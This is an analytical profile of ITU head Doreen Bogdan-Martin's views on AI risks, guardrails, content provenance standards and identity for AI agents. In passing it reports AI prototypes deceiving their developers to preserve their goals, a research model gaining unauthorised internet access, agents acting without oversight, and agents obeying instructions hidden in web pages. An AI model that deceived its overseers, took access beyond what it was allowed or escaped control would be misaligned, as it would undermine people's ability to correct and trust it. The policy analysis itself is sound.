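# Doreen Bogdan-Martin on AI Risk, Regulation and Safety

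## Her office and what it lets her do about AI

Doreen Bogdan-Martin is an American telecommunications official who heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU is based in Geneva and has 194 member states. It coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards for communication networks, and helps poorer countries get their people online. Bogdan-Martin speaks often about artificial intelligence (AI), especially at the AI for Good Global Summit, a conference ITU first held in Geneva in 2017. She uses "guardrails" as a general word for limits and safeguards on AI, which may be laws, technical standards or company practices. She calls for guardrails at the summit, but her office gives her very little power to impose them.

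Her background is in telecoms networks and their regulation, and she has not worked as an AI researcher. She started in 1989 at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles telecoms policy, and moved to ITU in 1994 as a policy analyst. Most of her work there concerned telecoms regulation and access. She helped set up a yearly meeting of the world's telecoms regulators, ran the department for strategy and membership from 2008, and later directed ITU's development bureau, which works with poorer countries.

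Governments first elected her Secretary-General in Bucharest in September 2022, with 139 of 172 votes. Her Russian opponent, Rashid Ismailov, got 25, according to ITU's official results page, *Elecciones*. That contest was partly about the internet. US officials backed her because they believed she would resist moves to put it under national governments' control, as Capacity's *International Telecommunication Union (ITU)* reported at the time. She won the second election, in Doha on 12 November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes and no challenger, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. That result shows that governments accept her, but without a rival candidate it can't show that they prefer her views on AI to anyone else's.

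### Standards, meetings and the limits of the job

ITU's Radio Regulations are a binding treaty that governs who may use which frequencies and orbits. ITU has no similar treaty for AI, so its main technical instrument there is the standard, an agreed specification for how a technology should work.

An ITU standard usually starts when a member brings a written contribution to a study group, a standing committee of experts on one field, such as security or multimedia. The member may be a government or one of the roughly 900 companies, universities and other organisations that have joined ITU. If the subject is unfamiliar, ITU may first set up a temporary focus group to survey it. The study group then writes a draft and revises it until its members can accept the text. Most technical drafts next go out for a four-week last call, and if nobody raises a substantive comment, the text becomes an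 ITU "Recommendation". Drafts with consequences for policy or regulation go through a slower process, in which ITU formally consults governments and a single government's objection at the final meeting can block approval.

The name is accurate, because a Recommendation is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Many are adopted almost everywhere anyway. Web browsers, for example, check a site's identity using certificates based on an ITU standard called X.509, and a site that ignored the format couldn't connect securely. The usual reason voluntary telecoms standards work is that equipment that doesn't follow them can't communicate with other equipment. It's less clear that the same incentive would exist for AI safety standards. A model runs just as well if its developer skips a safety test, so a standard for such tests would depend much more on laws, contracts or customers who insist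 on it.

Bogdan-Martin manages the organisation in which all this happens, but she doesn't write or approve the standards, or choose the head of the standardization bureau. Member states elect that person, and the heads of the radio and development bureaus, separately. ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* records that the latest of these elections took place the day after hers. ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. The right to submit proposals there belongs to the member states, according to ITU's *Documents*, a guide for delegates. A Council of 48 states governs between conferences.

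She can help prepare discussions, and ITU's 2026 policy forum is a fair example of how far that influence goes. As Secretary-General, she drafts the report that participants work from, which gives her real influence over what they discuss. But the Council chose the theme, and under the terms set out in a draft of that report (ITU, 2026), the forum "shall not produce prescriptive regulatory outcomes". It adopts non-binding opinions by consensus. None of the five topics the Council listed is specifically about AI, though the one on innovation could include it.

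Bogdan-Martin can propose that ITU study a problem, and she can ask governments to act. She cannot license AI developers, because no country has given ITU that authority, and she has no right to demand a model for testing. If she judged a system too dangerous to release, she could say so publicly, but the company and whichever government had jurisdiction over it would decide.

Her strongest power is to bring people together. The AI for Good summit of July 2026, held together with a sister forum on the information society, brought over 12,000 participants from 177 countries to Geneva, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Geneva also hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that month. The summit is ITU's own event, open to companies and researchers as well as officials, and it includes technology exhibits. The Dialogue is an intergovernmental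 meeting that the UN General Assembly created, and like the summit it does not make law.

Convening can still produce voluntary commitments. On 16 November 2026, ITU and the presidency of COP31, the UN climate conference, launched a pledge on AI's use of energy and other resources. ITU (2026) listed governments, companies, research institutions and civil society groups among the pledge's first backers, and signatories commit to measurable actions. Six days later, the climate talks broke down without a final agreement. A pledge can survive such a failure because it needs only the consent of its signatories, but for the same reason it places no duty on anyone else.

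### What governments have told her to do

Her formal instructions on AI come from Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which ITU member states adopted at the conference that first elected her. The resolution is narrow. Governments told the Secretary-General to focus on building networks that can support AI and on using AI to make networks more efficient. They also asked her to keep working with other UN agencies on beneficial uses, naming AI for Good, and to report every year. They acknowledged "opportunities and challenges" but did not use the words "risk" or "safety".

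At least some of the sponsors intended this narrowness. Before the 2022 conference, ITU circulated a draft from the United States and Canada in which governments would have declared that ITU's AI work "should remain within the mandate and core competencies" of a telecoms body. The adopted text has a similar limit. Two years later, the same two countries and Australia proposed a resolution on AI standards. In the version published by ITU (2024), they confined it to AI "in support of telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies).

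In practice, ITU's work seems to have spread somewhat beyond that. Bogdan-Martin's March 2026 report to the Council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), has three parts: "Solutions and Knowledge", "Skills and Capacity", and "Standards and Policy". Governments disagree about whether a telecoms agency that helps countries think about AI policy is giving useful advice or drifting into the governance of AI.

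That disagreement became public before Doha. The United States proposed rewriting Resolution 214 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who wants the resolution kept, described the proposal in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. By his account, the five other proposals on the resolution were modest. They came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam.

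This put Bogdan-Martin in an odd position, because the US government, which wanted ITU out of AI governance, had also nominated her to lead the agency. ITU published the nomination letter as *Candidacy for the Post of Secretary-General*.

AI was also caught up in an older dispute over how large a role ITU should have in governing the internet. In 2012 a conference in Dubai revised ITU's telecommunications treaty, but only 89 of 152 countries signed it; the United States, Japan, Germany and Britain were among those that refused. Some states came to Doha wanting to reopen that treaty. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, argued against any widening of ITU's mandate. It prefers the existing "multistakeholder" arrangement, in which engineers, companies and civil society groups decide alongside governments.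 It fears that if states negotiate the internet's technical design, the network may split along political lines. The dispute is more about the internet's technical infrastructure than about AI, but people who don't want ITU involved in domain names are unlikely to want it writing rules for AI models.

The conference ended on 27 November. Delegations from 179 states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's legal record, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, which drew on ITU's closing release, "Governments achieve consensus on AI, digital resilience and lunar communications". On AI, governments agreed to advance standards for security and interoperability (the ability of different makers' systems to work together) and to build up technical expertise in developing countries. Arete News' *ITU expands global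 digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) described this as an expansion of ITU's AI work. The conference's outcomes determine ITU's work programmes, as Gibson (2026) noted in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*.

It is harder to tell whether the American restrictions survived in some form. CircleID pointed out that the announcement did not explain how governments had settled the proposals about ITU's role in the internet, and that ITU had restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users. The published outcomes don't make this clear for AI either. Standards for security and interoperability are the kind of technical work ITU has always done, so a conference could reach consensus and endorse them while either keeping or dropping a ban on work about governance and ethics.

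### The pressures on what she says

Bogdan-Martin works for governments that disagree about whether the UN should have any part in AI governance. On 25 November, during the Doha conference, a UN committee in New York approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and that the United States and the European Union had objected. Nearly all the world's states also belong to ITU. If she endorsed one bloc's model of regulation, she would be criticising others whose agreement she needs for her budget and plans.

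Companies also belong to ITU, their engineers sit in its study groups, and the summit depends on them for speakers, demonstrations and sponsorship. A Secretary-General who regularly attacked AI developers by name might find it harder to get these for the next summit.

One would therefore expect anyone in this job to speak about AI in broad terms, stress cooperation and avoid naming culprits. Her doing so doesn't show whether she is sincere, because someone who really believed that inclusion and shared standards were the way to make AI safe would give much the same speeches as someone who was merely being careful. Her second term may help a little to show which is true of her. The ITU Convention, one of the organisation's basic treaties, allows a Secretary-General to be re-elected only once, so from January 2027 she will no longer have another election for this post to consider. If she becomes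 noticeably blunter, electoral caution was probably one reason for her earlier restraint. If she doesn't, the other pressures on her could explain it, but she may also have been saying what she thinks all along.

### Where her views are on record

ITU publishes many of her speeches with the note "as prepared for delivery". These texts are the best evidence of the exact wording she and her staff chose to put on record, and they allow a fair comparison from year to year. They are weaker evidence of what she said aloud, since she may have cut or added passages.

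Her forewords are a good guide to ITU's position but are less useful for learning her own views, especially where they might differ from it. According to her foreword to ITU's report on its activities from October 2022 to December 2025, the agency "stands at the forefront of this global evolution" in digital technology. Almost any head of ITU could have signed that statement.

Press interviews are useful because journalists choose the questions, but they also choose which of her words to quote, as they do when reporting her speeches. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026), which covers her opening address in Doha, quotes one sentence directly, on the need for countries to work together on resilient systems. It only paraphrases the part closest to AI, about emerging technologies advancing faster than institutions can adapt, so the idea can be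 attributed to her with some confidence, but not the exact words.

She also takes part in sponsored conversations, where a company or media partner pays for the event and usually supplies the host. She may talk more freely there than in a formal speech, and these sessions are useful for seeing what she brings up unprompted. But a host with a commercial interest in keeping the conversation pleasant has little reason to press her on awkward points, so she may leave a danger unmentioned only because nobody asked about it. In all these settings, she may also be relaying someone else's warning. Passing on a scientist's fear shows that she thinks the audience should hear it, but not necessarily that she shares it.

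## What she says the risks are

Bogdan-Martin gave an early account of AI's dangers in July 2023, when she described three possible futures at the first AI for Good summit after ChatGPT appeared. In the good one, according to Global Issues' *UN chief says regulation needed for AI to ‘benefit everyone’* (2023), people use AI to cure cancer and Alzheimer's, speed up clean energy and raise crop yields. In the bad one, AI destroys jobs and nobody can stop the spread of disinformation. In the last, the technology works but only wealthy countries benefit, partly because, in ITU's written version of the remarks, guardrails were too timid and left too many people out. She repeated the scenarios to journalists in April 2024, in *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable* (2024), and added bias to the bad future. None of the three scenarios, as she retold them, involved people losing control of AI, a risk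 she raised in later speeches.

### The harms she names

The danger she stressed in 2024 was deepfakes, which are images, video or recordings that AI has made or altered to pass as real. In her summit keynote of 30 May, *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, she called 2024 the biggest election year in history and said deepfakes and disinformation had also made it the most contentious. She said such misuse threatened democracy, young people's mental health and cybersecurity, and mentioned watermarking as part of the answer. She didn't cite an election that a deepfake had changed or disrupted, so this was a warning about what could happen. In her 2025 and 2026 summit keynotes, she mentioned neither elections nor deepfakes, most likely because of the election calendar.

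Her clearest example of bias is in her keynote of 8 July 2026, *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*. She asked the audience to imagine a woman late in pregnancy who asks a popular chatbot, in English, about her swollen legs. The chatbot would probably warn her about pre-eclampsia, a complication that by Bogdan-Martin's figure kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. If a second woman asks the same question in Kiswahili, the chatbot may give her a different answer, or even tell her not to worry.

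This is a thought experiment. She said the second woman "might" get worse advice, and she named no test in which a chatbot had given it. Her factual claim was broader, that AI systems often do worse in underrepresented languages. The 70,000 deaths illustrate the danger of missing the symptoms and aren't an estimate of deaths from bad chatbot advice. She then described the work of Israel Adegoke, an engineer from Lagos who built a speech recognition system that runs offline on basic devices and tuned it for Kiswahili. His language model for health questionnaires won a competition that ITU held with Zindi, a platform for data-science contests.

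A year earlier, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), she described a case that she presented as real. Smallholders in West Africa gave up on an app for diagnosing livestock from images because it kept getting the diagnosis wrong. Its developers had trained it on foreign breeds. The farmers evidently noticed the errors, but a pregnant woman with no doctor nearby may have no way to tell that an answer is wrong. That makes the Kiswahili case more worrying, even though it is imagined.

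The risk she raises most often is exclusion. In 2024 and 2025 she said that 2.6 billion people had never been online; by July 2026 her figure was 2.2 billion. In her view, connecting them wouldn't be enough, because countries also differ in what they can build. She said in 2025 that researchers had found AI data centres in only 32 countries, leaving more than 150 without any, and in 2026 that developed countries were adopting AI more than twice as fast as developing ones. In April 2026 she called this "a second great divergence", between countries that shape AI and those "merely consuming it" (Global Issues, *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*, 2026). At a summit in New Delhi that February, she said the digital divide must not become "the AI divide" (Okonji, *ITU Moves to Democratise Artificial Intelligence for Global Inclusivity*, 2026). She also told the news agency AFP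 that the shortage of women working in AI is part of the problem (SpaceDaily, *Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation*, 2025).

This AI risk is unusual because the harm comes from going without AI. It is also in tension with her complaint, discussed below, that people are putting AI everywhere too quickly. Spreading AI faster would help reach the billions of people who lack it, but would leave less time to check its effects. The Kiswahili and livestock examples suggest how she would reconcile the two concerns, since giving people a tool that doesn't work for them does little to include them. But in these speeches she doesn't say whether a poor country should take an unproven system now or wait five years for a tested one.

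She says less about jobs. In 2025 she reported "growing concerns" about widespread job displacement, and in 2026 she herself spoke of "workforces being disrupted". She gave no number either time. Gilbert Houngbo, who heads the UN's International Labour Organization, made a bolder forecast at her 2024 summit. He said millions of jobs would be lost and millions created, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*.

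She does give a figure for electricity, saying in July 2026 that AI's use of it was on track to more than double by 2030. She didn't give the starting level, so a listener can't tell whether the doubling would strain power grids or barely affect them. The concern has at least led to a pledge on AI's use of energy and other resources, which ITU helped launch that November.

Bogdan-Martin has put more emphasis on children over time. In 2024 she mentioned young people's mental health in the same sentence as cybersecurity. In 2026 she called protecting children "a matter of absolute urgency", said she felt the responsibility as a mother, and said people of all ages need to know when to refuse to hand a decision to a machine. She was vague about how AI might harm children. She came closest to describing a specific harm in 2025, when she warned of people forming emotional dependencies on AI systems,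 though she didn't limit that to children.

### The benefits she sets against them

In May 2024 Bogdan-Martin said that AI could speed up progress on 70 per cent of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's aims for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and climate. She added that UN agencies were using AI in more than 400 projects, twice as many as a year earlier. Neither figure measures results. The 70 per cent refers to potential, and an AI tool could help a little with a target that the world still misses by a wide margin. Some of the 400 projects may have achieved nothing.

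Her individual cases are more persuasive. She described Muhammed, a Pakistani boy who received a bionic arm at four from a start-up called Bioniks and first asked for a shirt he could button himself. She also described Ultrasound AI, an American company that predicts premature births and had taken its system to Ghana. At the close of the 2025 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2025), she highlighted a paraplegic Brazilian who had driven a Formula One car through a brain-machine interface, and software that estimates glucose levels from a person's voice to help manage diabetes where clinics have little equipment.

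Several of these examples came from start-ups and exhibitors at her own summit, so they had already been selected as successes. They still show what she thinks people would lose if fear of AI kept it from them. She said in 2024 that a baby dies from prematurity every 40 seconds, a figure that makes delay look harmful too.

### What she has said about losing control

On 29 May 2024, at a day of governance talks before the main summit, Bogdan-Martin said the risks of AI, more than its benefits, "keep us all awake at night". Amu TV's *AI risks ‘keep us awake at night,’ UN summit hears* attached the remark to "unregulated" AI, a word she hadn't used in that sentence. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2024) shows that she was explaining why a summit about AI's uses now had a day on governance. She went on to warn that too few people hold power over the technology, which she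 called risky and "ethically precarious". Out of context, her remark about lying awake could be mistaken for a warning about human extinction.

In her keynote the next day, she said that generative AI had brought the world a step closer to human-level AI. An AFP report in The Star, *UN* (2024), quoted her as saying "We've let the genie out of the bottle." In her prepared text, that sentence begins "For many". She may have dropped those words on stage, or AFP may have cut them, but the view her text attributed to many people appeared in the report as her own.

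Her most quoted statement came on 8 July 2025. *UN summit confronts AI's dawn of wonders and warnings* (Mishra, 2025) quotes her as saying that the "biggest risk we face is not AI eliminating the human race", and that the bigger risk was "the race to embed AI everywhere" without understanding what that would mean for people and the planet. Less than a minute later, she told the same audience that AI prototypes had learned in tests to deceive their own developers to preserve their objectives. She called this "a chilling reminder of how high the stakes can actually get" if people build systems they can't fully control. She then said that leaving the most vulnerable further behind was what kept her up at night.

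In July 2026 Bogdan-Martin spent more of her keynote on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction. She said agents might soon edit their own code and build other agents, with little or no human oversight. She also said some people warn that the next AI system "could be the last one we are ever able to control".

With "some warn", she was reporting other people's view, without saying who they were or whether she agreed. The sentence led into her appeal to the audience to stay in charge. A month earlier, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), the UN's own scientific panel on AI had warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of people who meant to cause damage. In her keynote, she mentioned the panel's first evidence but not that finding. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI loss of control* that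 academics, leading AI companies and even governments now discuss the worry.

She has come closest to endorsing such warnings in an interview that GZERO Media (2026) published on 10 July 2026, in partnership with Microsoft. She said that "the warnings around artificial intelligence are real" and that the opportunities are too. But GZERO's summary of the conversation mentions jobs, unequal access, trust, security and governance, so she may not have had loss of control in mind. Opening the Global Dialogue four days earlier, she called AI "perhaps the most consequential" technology yet and listed no risks (*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

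Probably only Bogdan-Martin's emphasis changed between 2025 and 2026. The later speech sounds more alarmed because she replaced the comparison with extinction with a vivid warning about control. But she had already said in 2025, in her own voice, that systems beyond full control would be a serious matter, and her 2026 sentence on that point commits her to less. In 2026 she does assert that agents may soon build agents, which is a prediction about technology. She hasn't withdrawn the 2025 ranking, and she gave no probability for catastrophe in either speech.

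### Whether hasty deployment is the bigger risk

The 2025 claim depends on several premises, some much stronger than others. One is that companies and governments are racing to put AI into everything. She supported this with agents that book holidays, AI avatars that read the news, and a projected market of $4.8 trillion by 2033, and few people would dispute it. Another is that they are doing so without enough understanding. The livestock app is a fair illustration, but one example can't establish how common the problem is. A third is that this ignorance causes serious harm. She listed ways it might: people mistake fluent text for real meaning, come to depend on chatbots, or hand important decisions to software.

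Even if all of that is true, the risk of AI killing everyone could still be greater. The claim also assumes that the harm from hasty deployment outweighs the danger of extinction, and she gave no argument for this. If anything, the deceptive prototypes are evidence against it.

A simple calculation shows how much that premise has to carry. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of deaths:

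0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

Pre-eclampsia would take over 1,100 years to kill that many people at 70,000 deaths a year. Even if bad chatbot advice caused all those deaths, which nobody suggests, the expected loss would be far smaller. This calculation also doesn't count the people who would have been born later.

The 1% is made up, and the expected toll changes in proportion to it. At one in 10,000 the toll is 800,000 deaths, and at one in a million it is 8,000, which ordinary harms could easily exceed. Experts disagree about where in that range, or above it, the true probability lies. In New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), members of the same UN panel that had warned of catastrophic harm objected to apocalyptic language. One of them, Joelle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what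 they know and don't know. Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, though the point doesn't depend on her. Ranking extinction below hasty deployment on expected deaths still requires confidence that extinction is very unlikely, and a dispute among experts is a poor basis for that confidence.

Another reply is that present harms are certain and extinction is speculative. This is a good reason to act on present harms now, because governments can observe them, measure them and check whether a remedy worked. It's a weaker reason to call them bigger, because an unlikely harm can still be serious enough to guard against, as when people insure their houses against fire. The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out much that she cares about, such as a farmer losing a livelihood or a teenager growing dependent on a chatbot. Deciding how many such losses equal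 one death requires a moral judgment.

The best defence of her claim is that hasty deployment contributes to both dangers. An organisation that installs a system it doesn't understand may give bad medical advice this year, and a few years later may give a more capable system access it should never have had. Her sentence also compares an outcome, extinction, with one of its possible causes, the race. If she meant that governments should deal with the race first, the calculation is no objection, because slowing the race would lower both risks. But the risks overlap only partly. A company could build a dangerous model in its own laboratory and lose control of it before selling it to anyone, and a rule about where hospitals and banks may use AI wouldn't cover that case. Her claim is therefore reasonable but incomplete as advice about priorities, and it lacks the support it needs as a literal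 ranking of risks by size.

### Her idea of human agency

Bogdan-Martin's 2026 keynote centres on the word "agency". She granted that AI systems increasingly act for people with growing autonomy, but said that agency in the full sense also requires judgement, discernment and moral responsibility, which belong to humans. She went further, concluding that "technology only has agency if and when we humans decide to give it".

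This is doubtful as a description of how AI systems behave. Developers train a model towards some goal and then find out, partly by testing, what it has learned to do. Nobody decided to give the prototypes in her 2025 speech the ability to deceive their developers. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company would have had little reason to pause if it had chosen to grant that access. If agents start building other agents with little human oversight, as she expects they may, people will have decided on the first agent but perhaps on none of the later ones.

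People can also give up control without ever deciding to. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, writes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that the loss of human agency might come with no "clear, dramatic moment" and might feel like a convenience while it was happening. For example, a bank might let software recommend loans, then let it approve the small ones, then stop employing people who could check the large ones. Each choice could look sensible, but together they would leave the bank unable to overrule the software, which it never chose.

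Her use of "we" is also questionable. She told her audience that everyone has AI agency, with or without access to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). That's true of some choices, such as learning a skill or refusing to use a product. But in 2024 she complained that too few people hold power over AI. If she was right, most people will have no say in how much autonomy the next model gets.

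Her sentence makes much better sense as a claim about responsibility. People build each system and connect it to a hospital's records or a bank's accounts, and someone could have refused. On this reading, "the AI did it" is never an excuse, and a court or a patient can always ask which people allowed it. This fits the rest of the speech, in which she defines human agency as the power "to decide whether, when, and how AI acts on our behalf". It also fits her audience of officials and engineers, who make such choices.

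But people can be responsible for a system they can't stop, just as a dog's owner is answerable for a bite even if the dog has slipped its lead and can't be called back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR in a report on KTTZ (2026) that once capable AIs hold enough power over things like factories and weapons, people can't recover from losing control of them. If he is right, people may be unable to reverse the decision to give AI agency, and Bogdan-Martin's appeal to use human agency well applies mainly before they make that decision.

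## Guardrails, and whether regulation slows innovation

Bogdan-Martin has been asking for guardrails since 2023 without quite defining them. In her keynote *AI for Good Global Summit* on 6 July 2023, she asked the audience to help the world understand what kinds of regulations and guardrails AI needed "right now", but did not offer an answer of her own.

At that point she implied that the answer would include law. Her good future came about through "enacting global governance frameworks allowing innovation to flourish", and in her article *A call to action for inclusive, safe and responsible AI*, the bad one began "With no regulations in place". In her closing remarks at the same 2023 summit, she passed on bold proposals from participants, including a registry of AI applications and a new body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. She said people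 needed to analyse what was feasible. For ITU itself, she promised mainly standards, policy advice and training.

Law has since become less prominent in her lists. In April 2024 Bogdan-Martin called technical standards "a prerequisite for the effective implementation of guardrails", which distinguishes them from the guardrails themselves. In her February 2026 speech, *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the foundations she listed were "Standards, Skills, and Solutions". Two months later, in *29th session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Sustainable Development* (2026), she complained that governance "can feel stuck at the starting line", but the three gaps she wanted to close were in infrastructure, investment and capacity.

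In July 2026, Bogdan-Martin told GZERO Media that it was time "to move from principles to practice", and ITU used the same phrase in the headline of *From principles to practice* (2026). ITU had already used a similar phrase in the title of its report on the 2024 governance talks, *AI Governance Day - From Principles to Implementation*. Her call for the same move two years later suggests that progress had been slow.

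"Guardrails" can mean a binding law, such as a ban on unlabelled deepfakes backed by fines; a voluntary standard, such as a common format for the labels; or skills and institutions, such as a regulator whose staff know how to check the labels. Bogdan-Martin is specific about standards and skills but vague about law. In her July 2026 keynote, *Together for AI for Good*, she said ITU's AI Skills Coalition had 70 partners and offered more than 200 courses in 13 languages. In the same keynote, she mentioned "enacting a policy solution" as one of several things a listener might do. She doesn't ask governments in any of these speeches to license developers, ban a particular use or require a test. She may privately favour such rules, but she leaves them to governments, which is unsurprising because ITU can't impose them.

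### Marking real and fake content

The standards therefore best show what her guardrails would do. One effort concerns deepfakes. In her 2024 keynote, Bogdan-Martin said ITU had brought together experts on watermarking and content verification. According to ITU (2025), it released two documents on the subject in July 2025 with two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC.

One is a signed record of origin. When a camera or editing program saves a picture, it computes a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It records the hash with details such as the device and any edits, signs the record with a secret key, and attaches it to the file. A viewer's software later recomputes the hash, compares it with the recorded one, and checks the signature against the signer's public key. It also checks a certificate showing whose key it is, much as a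 browser does with a website. If everything matches, the picture has not changed since that person or company signed it. It may still mislead, because a photographer can stage a scene or point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake.

The other method is a watermark in the picture itself. An image generator shifts pixel values slightly, in a pattern too faint to see, and a detector measures how closely a picture matches that pattern. Because the pattern is spread through the pixels, it can survive some cropping and compression. The detector's makers have to choose how close a match must be. A lower threshold catches more marked pictures that someone has blurred or resized, but it also flags more unmarked ones.

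Both methods can fail. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the signed record, and a website may discard the record when it recompresses an upload. Heavy editing or running the picture through a second AI model can destroy a watermark. More fundamentally, some fakes never carry a mark, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the marking off.

Some invented numbers show what a missing mark would tell a viewer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, and 60% of those carry a mark that survives. The software catches 120 and leaves 880 unmarked pictures, 80 of which are fake:

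80 ÷ 880 ≈ 9%

That is better than the 20% the viewer started with. But the remaining 80 probably include most of the pictures made to deceive, since their makers had the best reason to remove the mark.

ITU's 2025 report recommended that social media platforms verify images and videos before sharing them, according to Boston Global Forum's *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes* (2025). This would help with stripped records, because a platform that checks records has a reason to preserve them. It would do little about material that was never marked, unless platforms treated everything unsigned as suspect, including a witness's video of a crime filmed on an old phone. These standards are most useful to honest publishers. An election office could prove that a video came from it, but a voter looking at an unsigned clip of a candidate would still have to judge it some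 other way.

### Identity for AI agents

The newer effort concerns AI agents. In her 2026 keynote, Bogdan-Martin pointed out that agents buying and selling on people's behalf have no passports or ID numbers, and asked, "Who are they?" The next day, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, with a first meeting planned for Paris that November. Its planned outputs include shared definitions, technical designs and criteria for assessing agents continuously.

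ITU's security study group already had 25 work items on agents, 17 of them just created, according to ITU's *Update of SG17 on agentic AI* (2026). The group's chair, Arnaud Taddei, had said earlier in the year, in an article published by ITU, that there was "absolutely no model" for securing agents across different companies' systems. The Next Web (2026) correctly observed that ITU was starting with "a focus group rather than a rulebook", though ITU normally starts this way on an unfamiliar subject.

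Suppose a traveller asks an agent with such an identity to book a flight for under $400. The company that runs the agent holds a certificate from an issuer the airline trusts. The airline's system sends the agent a random number, the agent signs it with the company's secret key, and the airline checks the signature against the certificate. The number is new each time, so a thief can't reuse an old signature. If the signature is valid, the airline knows the agent holds that company's key.

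To confirm that the traveller agreed, it still needs a signed statement from them naming the agent, the $400 limit and an expiry date. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, argues for this kind of verifiable consent in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). McConvey's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (2026) also treats an agent's identity and its authority as separate problems.

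These safeguards would be useful because the airline could refuse a $900 booking, the police could trace a fraudulent agent to its operator, and the issuer could cancel a certificate. But they wouldn't ensure that an agent works properly. An agent with perfect credentials can still book the wrong month or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

ITU accepts on the focus group's own page that "identity alone is insufficient" and that the further issue is whether, and when, to trust an agent to act. Bogdan-Martin was less precise in her keynote, where she said trusted identities would let agents work with people "safely across critical domains". The group plans to develop benchmarks for behaviour, but that is much harder than verifying identity. An operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the certificate stays valid. If agents start building other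 agents, as Bogdan-Martin expects, someone will also have to decide whether the new agents inherit their builder's credentials. If an agent escaped its operator's control, only services that turned away agents without valid credentials would stop it, and it might still have its own.

### What she has said about innovation

Bogdan-Martin doesn't seem ever to have flatly denied that regulation can slow innovation, though other officials have. In the Council of Europe's *Tech regulation and innovation should go hand in hand*, for example, a speaker urged people to avoid "the false choice" between the two. Her statements are more careful, and they differ from one another.

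In April 2024 she spoke of finding the "right balance between innovation, inclusion, and regulation". On 29 May, in the text published by ITU, she said people should view governance "not as an inhibitor, but as an enabler". She attributed this view to a UN advisory body but plainly agreed with it, adding her own argument that global standards give the market certainty and make innovation easier for large and small companies. In her keynote the next day, she said the real challenge was "to foster responsible AI without stifling innovation", and called this "a delicate balance to strike". She thus implicitly conceded that some regulation could stifle innovation.

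Her foreword to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) does not address whether regulation slows innovation. She wrote that the challenge was "not whether to govern artificial intelligence" but to make sure governance steers it in the right direction. Someone could agree with that whether they thought regulation slowed innovation but was necessary, or thought it did not slow innovation at all.

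The closest she has come to denying a trade-off between regulation and innovation is in ITU's closing statement of 10 July 2026, which quotes her as saying that "AI governance, innovation and digital development are not separate challenges". The rest of the statement covers attendance, new groups and skills, not the drawbacks of regulation. Her sentence is compatible with a trade-off, because challenges can be connected by competing for the same resources, as rent and food do for a family on a tight budget.

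### Whether good rules pay for themselves

Her remarks suggest an argument that good rules needn't slow innovation. Rules and standards make people trust AI, and people adopt what they trust. Common standards also make AI cheaper to build and sell. A larger market that is cheaper to serve then gives companies more reason to innovate.

Bogdan-Martin said in April 2024 that "without standards, we cannot build trust". Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025), an opinion article by Ron De Jesus, makes a similar case. De Jesus credits privacy laws with reassuring the public about devices such as wearable health monitors, and with pushing companies to improve encryption. He gives no data, and he works for a company that sells privacy software. His examples are plausible, but people may have bought the devices because they liked them.

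Trust probably helps adoption, but it is less clear that adoption depends on it. A hospital may well refuse a system that nobody has certified, but AI agents have spread without any common standard for their identity. Bogdan-Martin said in July 2026 that agent traffic had overtaken human activity on the internet. Seizo Onoe, ITU's elected standards director, was probably more accurate when he wrote in *AI for Good 2026* that "automated traffic" had passed 50 per cent (Onoe, 2026). That category normally includes search-engine crawlers and simple scripts as well as AI agents, but companies clearly still deployed agents without waiting for standards.

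The claim about costs is the strongest of the three. If ten countries each require a different $100,000 test, a company selling in all of them pays $1 million, and one shared test at the same price would save it $900,000. This supports having the same rule everywhere, but it doesn't show that the rule is worth having. The remaining $100,000 is also a tenth of the income of a start-up that earns $1 million a year, but a tiny share of a very large company's income.

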